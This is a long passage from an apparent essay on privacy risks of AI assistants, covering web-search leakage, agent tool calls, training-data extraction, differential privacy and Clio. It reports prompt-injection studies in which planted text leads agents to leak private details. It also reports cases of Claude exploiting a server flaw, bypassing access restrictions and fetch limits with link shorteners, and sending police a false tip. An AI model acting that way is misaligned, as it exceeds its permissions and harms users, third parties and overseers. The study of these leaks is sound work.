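| 100 characters per query | The model cannot send out a long message in one search | A name and an illness fit easily |
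| Five queries per prompt | A malfunctioning model can do less damage | The count restarts with the next prompt |
| The app shows the exact queries | Users and researchers can notice excessive detail | The query has already left |
| Users can turn search off | No queries leave | The model can use only what it already knows |

One reason Meta gives for limiting the number of queries is prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text the model will read. Yet the white paper's table of threats says prompt injection exposes no data to outsiders because features built on Private Processing share nothing with anyone else, which cannot be true while web search is on.

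Meta could at least avoid seeing the text of each query if the sealed machine encrypted it for the search company. Meta's servers would still pass the query on, but Meta would see only its size and timing, while the search company would still read the text.

### Tools, email and memory

An agent is an assistant that carries out a task in several steps using tools, such as programs that fetch web pages, read email or fill in forms. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and supplies the values it needs, such as a recipient and a message. Every outside service that receives a call can observe part of what the user is doing.

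The developer's promises do not bind these services. Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* says that the basic version of the tool is eligible for zero data retention, but warns that a website's publisher may keep any information Claude puts into the address it fetches. The developer may also own the outside service. If Google ran its main assistant in sealed machines and the assistant sent a message through Gmail, the text would end up on Google's ordinary servers.

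An agent that remembers months of conversations can reveal more in a careless call, because all of that material is available to it when it books a hotel. A long-running agent also makes many more calls than a chat does, often while the user is doing something else.

Agents can reveal a task without sending any private text. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that investigate a question by visiting 70 to 140 internet domains. They recovered over 73 per cent of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts from only the addresses the agents visited and the timing of the visits. Over several sessions they also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The observer in their study was a network operator such as an internet provider, so running the agent on one's own computer would not prevent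 this. A developer that carries a sealed agent's traffic could see the same addresses and timing.

Websites can learn from an agent's choices too. If a page offers four links on different subjects and the agent follows one, the site learns up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits about the task. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used such choices to reconstruct what users had asked, testing four agents with three underlying models. Their reconstructions scored 0.89, where 1 means recovering every concept in the question and adding no wrong ones. Four existing defences changed the score by less than 0.03. Defences that look for private text in outgoing messages can't detect this leak, because the choices contain no private text.

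### How well agents withhold what a task does not need

Permission systems usually control which tools an agent may use, but not which facts it may pass to each one. Tests of what an agent passes on rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. For example, information about a patient's illness may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer.

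*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated email, calendar, document and other applications. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send the hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent found the candidate's background check and included sensitive details that the manager did not need. The researchers had checked that each task could be completed without the protected information.

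Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, disclosing protected information in 32.5 per cent of tasks. The agent that used Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4 per cent. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. An attestation would have been identical for all five runs because the weights had not changed.

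The agents protected obvious secrets best. On average they leaked credit-card information 17.1 per cent of the time and American social security numbers 29.4 per cent, but booking details 76.5 per cent and personal preferences 84.7 per cent. They leaked most from calendars. A calendar entry for an appointment at a testing clinic is a booking detail, and it would reveal a good deal about the man with the blood test.

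These rates do not represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues rewrote the users' instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without other documents. They also used language models to judge which disclosures were inappropriate. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a similar benchmark, found that 12 of 15 agents leaked in more than half of its scenarios, but it cautions readers to use the figures to rank agents, not to estimate risk in practice. Several of the agents that were best at completing tasks were among the leakiest, so greater ability alone does not seem to solve the problem.

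Part of the leakage comes from outside the model's weights. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the same model's leakage could differ by more than 10 percentage points depending on the framework, the ordinary software that runs the model and connects it to tools. Researchers can inspect that software, and a developer can improve it without retraining the model.

*GapLeak* (2026) describes a weakness in the precaution of giving an agent only the data and sources its task requires. When a web form asks for something the user has not supplied, the agent can disclose private information while still pursuing the user's original task. Forms often also ask about other people, such as family members, travel companions and referees, who never chose to use the assistant and cannot change its settings.

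### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Strangers can make leaks more likely by writing text that an agent will read. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a legitimate task, an invented user's profile, and a document that presented private details from the profile as necessary for the task. The models were allowed to see those details but not to pass them on.

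Each of the five model configurations made 24 tool calls, and 20.8 to 75.0 per cent of them contained protected details, depending on the configuration. The strictest privacy instructions reduced the overall rate from 20 calls in 30 to 8 in 30. All eight came from the three Claude configurations, and none from the two DeepSeek configurations. There were too few calls for the ranking to mean much, and no data left the test machine. But the results show that a written instruction to the model is not a reliable barrier. Meta's instruction that its model include only necessary details in a search has the same weakness.

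Anthropic warns in its documentation that its web fetch tool can expose data when Claude processes untrusted text alongside sensitive information, and recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. That advice is hardly practical for a personal assistant, because strangers write much of the email it reads. Sealed hardware does not prevent this exposure, because the machine is running the software it is supposed to run.

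### Actions that nobody asked for

A model may also use its outside connections in ways that neither the user nor an attacker requested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
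- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its fetch tool.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

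These cases mainly involve unauthorised actions, not leaked conversations, and Anthropic says their impact was minimal. They don't show how common such behaviour is, because the company did not give the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic had earlier judged that the misbehaviour in a more serious group of incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That judgement is less reassuring about the police tip, because agents ordinarily fill in forms on websites.

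The link-shortening cases matter most for a sealed assistant because the model found a way around limits that engineers had placed on its fetch tool. A developer that relies on such limits to keep conversations private has to expect its own model to get around them too.

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, starting in July 2026. The developer of a sealed assistant would have no user transcripts to review. It could still test the model before release, but afterwards it would depend on users noticing something wrong or affected websites complaining. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Switching it off for users would be much harder, because many want an assistant that can search the web.

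### Narrowing the way out

A developer can replace free text with fixed templates. For a weather forecast, the model might choose one of 10,000 towns and one of seven days. That allows 70,000 different requests, so each one carries at most log₂ 70,000 ≈ 16 bits, compared with 657 for a free-text search of 100 characters. An ordinary program can enforce the limit, and researchers can read that program.

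Templates work for weather, sports scores and exchange rates, but most questions do not fit one. A template with a free-text field for "details" loses most of the benefit. Rules about web addresses can fail too. Anthropic's chat service lets Claude fetch only the exact addresses that the user typed or the search tool returned. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in this design.

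Another remedy is to ask the user before the model sends anything out. Meta shows people their search queries after they are sent, but it could show them beforehand. To avoid constant interruptions, *ArguShield* (2026) sorts the values in a tool call into those the agent may send without asking, those that need the user's approval and those it must withhold. Its main measure of whether tasks still succeed assumes that the user approves every request. Real users may refuse a request that is necessary for the task, and after enough requests many will approve them all without reading them.

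Asking users to approve each action works for rare and serious ones, such as sending an email or submitting a form to the police, but not for a research task that visits 100 websites. Users also cannot spot a leak that looks harmless, such as an agent's choice between two links or an ordinary word that a badly trained model uses as a signal.

A local search index removes the need to send the query out. The operator copies a large collection of documents into the sealed machines, and the model searches it there. Meta already loads a list of trending topics, the same for every user, into its system. A useful index would be far larger and would need regular updates. The update schedule could not depend on what anyone has asked, because the downloads would then reveal the questions.

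Liang and colleagues tested a similar defence, which fetches a fixed number of pages without regard to the user's private information, then lets the agent choose among the local copies. This cut their score for reconstructing questions from 0.89 to 0.39, and for reconstructing user profiles from 0.80 to 0.39, without extra runs of the model. Some information still leaks, and a local index can't contain the whole web or be used to book a ferry ticket. But medical reference works change slowly, so an assistant could answer the question about the blood test from a local index almost as well as from a live search.

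Publishing the weights would let anyone run the attested model on invented conversations and count how often its searches reveal private details. If researchers tried *n* = 10,000 conversations and found no leak, the upper limit on the leak rate *p* at 95 per cent confidence would come from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/*n*, or 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar conversations a day would still have about 300 leaks a day. The estimate also covers only conversations like those in the test, so a model trained to leak only when a conversation contains a particular rare phrase would probably pass.

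Publishing the weights would give competitors the developer's most valuable asset and could expose any training text the model has memorised. Meta could take two smaller steps first. It could publish the system prompts, which anyone could read and which help determine what goes into a search. It could also let researchers run the private model on invented conversations inside a sealed machine and record every query it sends, without giving them a copy of the weights. The researchers could then compare digests to check that they were testing the same file that is used to serve the public.

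## What a developer learns by training on conversations

Training can carry details out of a conversation, as a web search can, but over months rather than seconds. When a developer trains a model on conversations, it adjusts the weights to fit what people wrote. Anyone who has the weights may later be able to recover some of that text, even if no employee read the chats. Under the earlier definition of non-observability, the weights are part of the developer's view *V*, so if leaving out a conversation would have changed the weights, *V* depends on that conversation.

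A developer that still has readable copies of the chats doesn't need to extract them from a model. Extracting chats from the weights matters once the developer has deleted those copies, or if training happens on users' phones or inside sealed machines, where the developer could never read the chats.

### From a chat to a change in the weights

Suppose the man with the blood test leaves training switched on. The developer's software selects his chat, removes the account number and makes a training example with two parts: a context (his question) and a target (the answer the model should learn to give). The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software measures how badly the model predicted the target with a quantity called the loss,

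loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the context and *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the target. The loss is high when the model gave the right tokens a low probability. The software then calculates the gradient, a list with one number per weight that records how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

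A single training step barely changes the model, and the software normally averages the gradients of many examples before each step. Most of what remains after averaging is common to many examples, such as how long alcohol markers stay in the blood. But if a target contains an unusual string, such as a small ferry's name beside its crew's shift pattern, the model can lower its loss on that string only by learning the string itself.

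Repetition in chats makes memorisation more likely. If a developer makes a separate training example from each turn, with all earlier turns as context, a detail from the first turn recurs in every later example. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* that this repetition increases memorisation in bots that book restaurants and hotels. Before replying, such a bot writes a structured summary of what the customer wants, including times and phone numbers. The training target includes this summary, but the customer's own words serve only as context.

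Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to recover the summaries rather than the customers' words. They ranked the bot's outputs by how likely each was to come from the training data and checked the top hundred. Without any hint, up to 67 per cent of individual details and 26 per cent of complete summaries were genuine. When the attacker already knew the beginning of a summary, the best results rose to 100 per cent for details and over 70 per cent for complete summaries. These figures are the share of guesses that were right, so they are a poor guide to how many customers were exposed. But they suggest that training only on an assistant's answers protects a user's phrasing better than the facts the user shares, since answers often restate those facts.

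Ratings affect the weights differently. When a user prefers one answer to another, the developer gets the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then trains the assistant to write answers that this model scores highly. The assistant is trained only on scores for its own answers, so little of the rated text can reach its weights. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the reward model and raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

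This simpler method seems to be worse for privacy. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that a direct method called IPO could memorise much more than RLHF did. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argued mathematically that DPO fits its preference data too closely, which makes it easier to find out whether a particular text was in the training data (membership inference). An employer with a letter from the man could use membership inference to test whether he had drafted it with an assistant.

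### What researchers have recovered

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that a language model can reproduce passages from its training data. They generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, an openly available model, and examined 1,800 that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including some with people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT output passages from its training data, even though OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries.

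Later commercial models also recited text from books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover eleven copyrighted books from four such models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In the best single runs for the first *Harry Potter* novel, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

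A famous novel is a poor guide to what happens to a private chat, because the novel is quoted and copied all over the web, while the chat may appear in the training data only once. Accidental recitation also seems to be rare. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models whose training data is public, so every output could be checked against it. When the models continued an ordinary sentence, the longest stretch they shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when they continued an actual training document. With no prompt or a single common word, the models often recited as much as they did under attack, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

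So another user is unlikely to stumble on the man's question. The developer can search its own model systematically, so it is much better able to find the question.

Developers use conversations in the later stages of training, so experiments on those stages come closer to showing what happens with chats. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million texts with OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and compared them with the 939,000 examples used to train it to follow instructions. Many were near copies. In one, the model reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed the incorrect answers in the multiple-choice list. Comparing the two texts by characters gave a similarity score of 0.70, below the usual threshold for memorisation, while comparing them by meaning gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing characters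 misses at least nine-tenths of what they recovered.

Both measures can mislead about privacy. A character-by-character comparison could miss a paraphrase of the man's question, which would expose him as much as the original. A story with the same plot but a different name, employer and illness may score as a near match in meaning, though it exposes no one.

The same researchers examined a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. It was rewarded for correct solutions and never trained to write the questions, yet it reproduced some of them word for word. The probability it assigned to some training questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This suggests that text used only as context may still leave a trace. The attack requires control over the formatting that surrounds a user's message. Companies normally keep that control to themselves, so the developers of closed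 models can apply the attack directly, but outsiders can't.

Information can also pass from one company to another. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes (further trains) an open model on its patients' chats. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) considers the case where whoever released the model had tampered with it beforehand. That party could later query the clinic's version and recover the patients' questions. Under ideal conditions, where the attacker knew every opening word used in the questions, the method recovered 94.9 per cent of the questions from a 32-billion-parameter model.

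### Telling memorised text from a good guess

A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. Almost any model will complete "The capital of France is". Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, separate the two cases by giving the model comparable text that it cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training ended. If *N* unseen passages serve as controls, the test computes

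*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect passage) / (*N* + 1).

With 999 controls and none scoring as high, *p* is 0.001, and predictability is a poor explanation for the result.

In one experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 correctly completed 7.54 per cent of training passages over 10 tokens, and 1.84 per cent of unseen passages. About 24 per cent of the apparent recitations could therefore have been good guesses. Completing a short string of ordinary prose is weak evidence of memorisation. Completing a ten-digit phone number is stronger evidence, because a model that had never seen the number would guess it about once in ten billion attempts.

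Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorise text that it will practically never produce. Based on their controls, a 50-token passage from a book could count as memorised by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷. A developer could not realistically find such a passage by generating text, but one that already suspects what someone wrote can feed that text to the model and measure its probability. The weights are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion about a user than for discovering something unknown.

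### Limiting what one person can change

Differential privacy makes the distinction between a person's data and a general pattern exact. Let *D* be a set of training data and *D*′ the same set without one person's contribution. Private training adds randomness, so let *M*(*D*) be the model that happens to come out. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

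Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. A model may still learn that many workers worry about employers' blood tests, because it would have learned this without any one of them.

With ε = 2, one contribution can make any outcome at most *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. If the developer thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the man's text was in the data, studying the weights could raise that to about 7 per cent at most. The limit holds whatever analysis the developer uses and whatever else it knows, provided it has not seen the original data or the noise.

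The standard way to train such a model, DP-SGD, changes the ordinary procedure in three places:

1. Clipping. The software computes the gradient *g* of each example separately. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a limit *C*, the software shrinks it to *C*, so no example can push the weights harder than that.
2. Noise. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to each entry of the total. These numbers have a standard deviation of σ*C*, where σ is the noise multiplier. Dividing by the number of examples gives the step.
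3. Accounting. Every step reveals a little about the examples in it. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over the whole run, taking into account how rarely each example takes part, and yields ε and δ.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google used this method to train an entire one-billion-parameter model. The training ran for 100,000 steps with σ ≈ 0.61, and each step combined about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Batches this large are needed because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes it. The training gave each sequence a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

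The researchers gave the finished model the first 50 tokens of each of roughly a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, but found some in all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract training text doesn't prove the model retains none of it. The differential privacy guarantee is therefore better evidence than the test.

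The loss of capability was large. The scores below are percentages on three standard tests.

| Model | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | School science (ARC-Easy) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 39.1 | 51.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, trained without privacy | 61.0 | 71.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 47.9 | 51.1 | 6.0 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. The comparison somewhat overstates how much privacy protection reduces performance, because VaultGemma also used an older architecture and training recipe than Gemma 3. General knowledge suffered most, as one would expect, because the noise that hides a private detail found in only three documents also hides an obscure fact found in only three.

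The later paper *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves DPO unchanged and adds privacy-related pairs to the preference data, then tests whether signs of memorisation change. This avoids the drawbacks of noisy training, but it puts no limit like ε on what the weights retain.

### Why the protected unit matters

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, about 750 words. Google trained the model on web documents, code and scientific articles, but a developer could apply the same guarantee to chats. A regular user of an assistant would fill many sequences, and the general rule for a group of *k* sequences multiplies ε by *k*. For someone who supplied 100 sequences, ε = 2 becomes 200, and *e*²⁰⁰ is about 7 × 10⁸⁶, which is too large to be a useful limit.

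The other parameter, δ, deteriorates even sooner. For *k* sequences, it grows to δ(*e*^(*k*ε) − 1)/(*e*^ε − 1). With VaultGemma's figures, it passes 1 at the thirteenth sequence, and from there the formula gives no guarantee. Thirteen sequences hold roughly 10,000 words, which a talkative user and a wordy assistant can produce in a week. Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so the ε for a short document could reach 14.

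A developer can instead make the user the unit of protection. The software combines everything a person wrote into one contribution before clipping it, so a year of chats can change the weights no more than a single message can. This reduces the model's quality more, because the noise is spread over far fewer users than sequences, and the model learns less from people who write a lot. It still doesn't fully protect a secret that several people share. If ten colleagues ask an assistant how to deal with the same man's drinking, the guarantee for him is ten times weaker than for each of them.

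### Training on phones and in sealed machines

Google began using federated learning in its phone keyboard, Gboard, in 2017. The server sends the current word-prediction model to a selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed, usually while it is charging and idle, and sends back only the change in the weights, so the typed text stays on the phone. The server averages these changes, weighting each by how much text produced it, and applies the result to the shared model.

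The weight changes from training on a conversation can reveal its text. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han showed that someone who sees a gradient can start with random text and adjust it until it produces the same gradient, which often recovers the original. Many language models also have a separate row of input weights for each word in their vocabulary, and training on a message may change only the rows for the words it contains. Anyone who sees which rows changed can then list the words in the message without this search.

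Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. In a basic version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. The server receives scrambled updates, but the random numbers cancel when it adds the updates together. The total is still unprotected, and a model trained on it can memorise a rare phrase, so Google added differential privacy. In 2022 it announced a Spanish-language Gboard model with a guarantee equivalent to an ε of about 9 for everything that one user contributed. Despite the higher ε, this is far stronger for someone with 100 sequences of text than VaultGemma's guarantee of 2, which covers only one sequence.

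Early keyboard models had a few million weights at most, but a phone can't train a large assistant. A developer could instead have phones encrypt their text for a trusted execution environment (TEE) and train the model there. Google researchers published a design like this in 2024. Attestation can show that the program clips every contribution, adds the promised noise and releases only the result.

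Training needs the noise because the developer receives the finished weights, whereas an answer from a sealed machine goes only to the user. Without noise, employees could not read the chats inside the sealed machine, but the developer would still receive a model that had memorised some of them. The developer could keep the weights sealed too and only let people query the model, but then it could, like anyone else, use queries to try to extract memorised chats.

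Sealed training is also difficult in practice. VaultGemma needed 2,048 chips working together, and sealing a training run of that size would mean protecting every chip and the connections between them. Engineers could not look at training examples when something went wrong, as they usually do.

### Apple's substitute for reading messages

Apple says that it doesn't use private personal data or user interactions to train its foundation models, the general models behind its AI features. It learns what people need in other ways. For example, to improve Genmoji, which draws custom emoji from short descriptions, Apple polls randomly chosen devices to check whether a particular phrase has appeared on them, and the devices sometimes send a random answer. Hundreds of people have to use a phrase before Apple can detect it.

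This works for "dinosaur in a cowboy hat" but not for a whole email, which nobody else will have written. For longer text Apple starts from messages that a language model has invented:

1. Apple generates many synthetic messages on different topics, for example an invitation to play tennis.
2. It converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices.
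3. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and picks the synthetic one that is closest.
4. The devices report their choices with added noise, and Apple learns which synthetic messages were most popular overall.
5. Apple uses the winners as training or test data, or generates variations on them and runs another round.

The emails never leave the device. Apple's models train on text that a model wrote, chosen by a noisy vote, so a person's own words can't directly enter the weights. However, the method misses anything the synthetic messages don't cover. If none of them resembles a sailor's question about a blood test, the device will pick the closest one, even if it's a poor match. Apple also can't learn from a vote on topics whether its model handled the real message well. Apple says only users who have opted in to sharing device analytics take part, and they may not be typical.

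### Deleting a chat after training

Cavoukian's fifth principle requires protecting data from when it is collected until it is destroyed. A developer can destroy a stored chat by erasing the file and waiting for its backups to expire. But if a model was trained on the chat before the user deleted it, erasing the file doesn't change the model's weights. Developers also often train a new model on the outputs of an older one, and Barbero and colleagues point out that the new model may then learn indirectly from the older one's training data.

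The reliable way to remove a deleted chat's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that chat, which no developer will do for every deletion. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data among many models and combining their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. A large assistant is a single model, and it would lose much of its ability if it were split this way.

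Developers can more easily train a model to stop reciting, but that only hides the text. *Memorization* (2025) examined a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that recited parts of several books. The version trained to follow instructions recited almost nothing. After it was fine-tuned on at least 500 more examples, it recited noticeably more of five books, including about 90 per cent of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but it did not resume reciting four others.

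Unlearning methods adjust a model's weights to remove particular information. One method, negative preference optimisation, treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer and lowers its probability. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well personal data stays hidden. They taught six small models to link people's names to their email addresses, using the archive of the energy company Enron, then trained them on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. Further fine-tuning on the models' own guesses, without any genuine addresses to learn from, raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points.

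In one comparison, recovery rose from 42 to 63 per cent, while a matching model that had never seen the addresses did not improve. The improvement therefore came from earlier exposure. The attack recovered much less after deliberate unlearning, so unlearning is more effective than letting a model forget. The attack was also much weaker when the pairs were random, which suggests that it relied partly on regularities in the addresses. The models had at most four billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

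Unlearning is also hard to rely on for protection from the developer, because the developer performs it and users cannot check whether it has kept the earlier weights. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit applies from the moment the model exists, and later fine-tuning cannot break that limit unless the new data contains the secret.

### When regulators count a model as anonymous

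If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and a user has no right to have anything erased from its weights. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, since they contain only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the national authorities, did not accept this as a general rule. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and regulators have to judge each model separately.

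A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the likelihood of extracting that data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the developer's own access to the weights. A filter that stops the model from reciting personal data in the chat window makes the data harder to obtain through queries, but no harder to extract directly from the model.

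The opinion lists differential privacy among the techniques that regulators should look for, but it sets no value for ε. It also warns that passing a test against known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. Researchers keep finding new attacks, so a developer that relies on testing alone would have to keep testing.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover anonymous data in general. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines offer a test for cases where nobody can trace how an inference arose. The assessor produces the anonymised data twice, once with a person's records and once without. A conclusion about that person depends on their records if it follows only from the first version, but is a conclusion about the population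 if it follows equally from both.

This is nearly the comparison of *D* and *D*′ that defines differential privacy. No developer could retrain a large model once for each user to make this comparison, but differential privacy limits the difference for every user in a single training run. A per-sequence guarantee would still fall short of the Board's standard, which covers every person in the data, because it would leave heavy users unprotected.

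The draft also says that anonymity can depend on who has access. A model might be anonymous to someone who can only chat with it but not to the developer that has the weights. Companies should not call data "de-identified" if the people in it remain identifiable, and removing only the account number from stored chats may not meet this standard. The draft gives little weight to a holder's lack of motive to identify anyone, because motives change and outside pressure may force the holder to do it. A developer that trained on chats in the ordinary way would find it hard to show that its model was anonymous to the developer itself.

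### What it costs to leave conversations out

A developer that never trains on users' chats can't learn about its users this way, because its weights don't depend on anything a user wrote. It also knows less about what people ask and where the answers fail them. Paid writers can invent questions, but they may not think of the ferry worker's, and they know less than he does about whether the answer helped.

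A developer seems able to build a good assistant without training on its users' conversations. Anthropic competed with OpenAI and Google for years before it began training on ordinary consumer chats. The later stages of training can also require only modest amounts of data. OLMo 2 used 378,000 preference comparisons and 29,900 reinforcement learning problems, in addition to its 939,000 instruction examples. A large company could buy or generate that much data.

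Generated examples can replace much of what real conversations provide. Barbero and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 930,000 examples extracted from another model. On most of eight tests, it roughly matched a model trained on the original examples, but it scored 50 per cent rather than 66 on following precise instructions. Such tests are a poor measure of whether an answer helped a worried person, which is where real conversations and ratings are probably most valuable. A developer could ask for volunteers, but they might mostly be people with little to hide.

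These substitutes also affect whether a developer in Europe can legally train on conversations. Developers that train on personal data without consent usually rely on legitimate interest, and the EDPB says the processing must be necessary for that interest. It isn't necessary if the developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data. Training on users' conversations will therefore become harder to justify as assistants built without them improve.

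## Measuring use across many people without reading individual chats

A developer that never trains on conversations still needs to know which tasks people bring to its assistant, where the answers fail, and whether the model flatters people, misleads them or makes them dependent on it. It could learn this from counts and general descriptions, without knowing that one particular man asked about his drinking and a blood test. But it would need a way to get those counts and descriptions without anyone reading the chats.

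### Faults that appear after release

Testing before release finds only the problems that testers think to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and praised bad ideas. Users could see this fault and posted examples online. A fault is harder to find when each person encounters it only once and has no reason to report it.

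Anthropic found faults of this second sort in its own safety classifiers in late 2024. It took a random sample of 500,000 Claude conversations, grouped them by topic, and had a model rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. Analysts compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the analysts examined the groups where the measures differed.

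The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers whose questions touched on security, and players discussing the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. A job-seeker whose CV set off a classifier would probably never have known, so Anthropic could not have relied on complaints to find these errors.

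### How Clio works

The tool behind this comparison is called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns raw conversations into descriptions of what many people are doing:

1. Extract. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted and in which language. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
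2. Cluster. Software converts each summary into an embedding and groups similar ones with a method called *k*-means. This places *k* centre points among the embeddings, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Drop small clusters. A cluster survives only if it contains enough conversations and enough different accounts.
4. Summarise. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from the cluster, along with some from just outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Its instructions again exclude private details.
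5. Audit. A model rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes those rated below 3, the level at which a description might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

The question about the blood test might end up in a cluster titled "explain medical test results". Anthropic does not publish the minimum cluster size. It also keeps *k* secret, because someone could use it to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

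Anthropic's staff checked 200 of the summaries by hand and found 96 per cent accurate. The most common mistake was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. About 3 per cent of conversations were in a cluster where they did not clearly belong. Clio assigned 94 per cent of 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages to the right one of 20 broad categories. It was right for only 84 per cent of a similar set of invented harmful conversations.

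To measure privacy, Anthropic ran the auditor on 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained private information, as did 1.5 per cent of the summaries. The auditor scored every cluster description 4 or higher. It had been right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, so these results are decent evidence about ordinary conversations, but little evidence about what happens when somebody is trying to get information out.

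### A barrier made of judgement and rules

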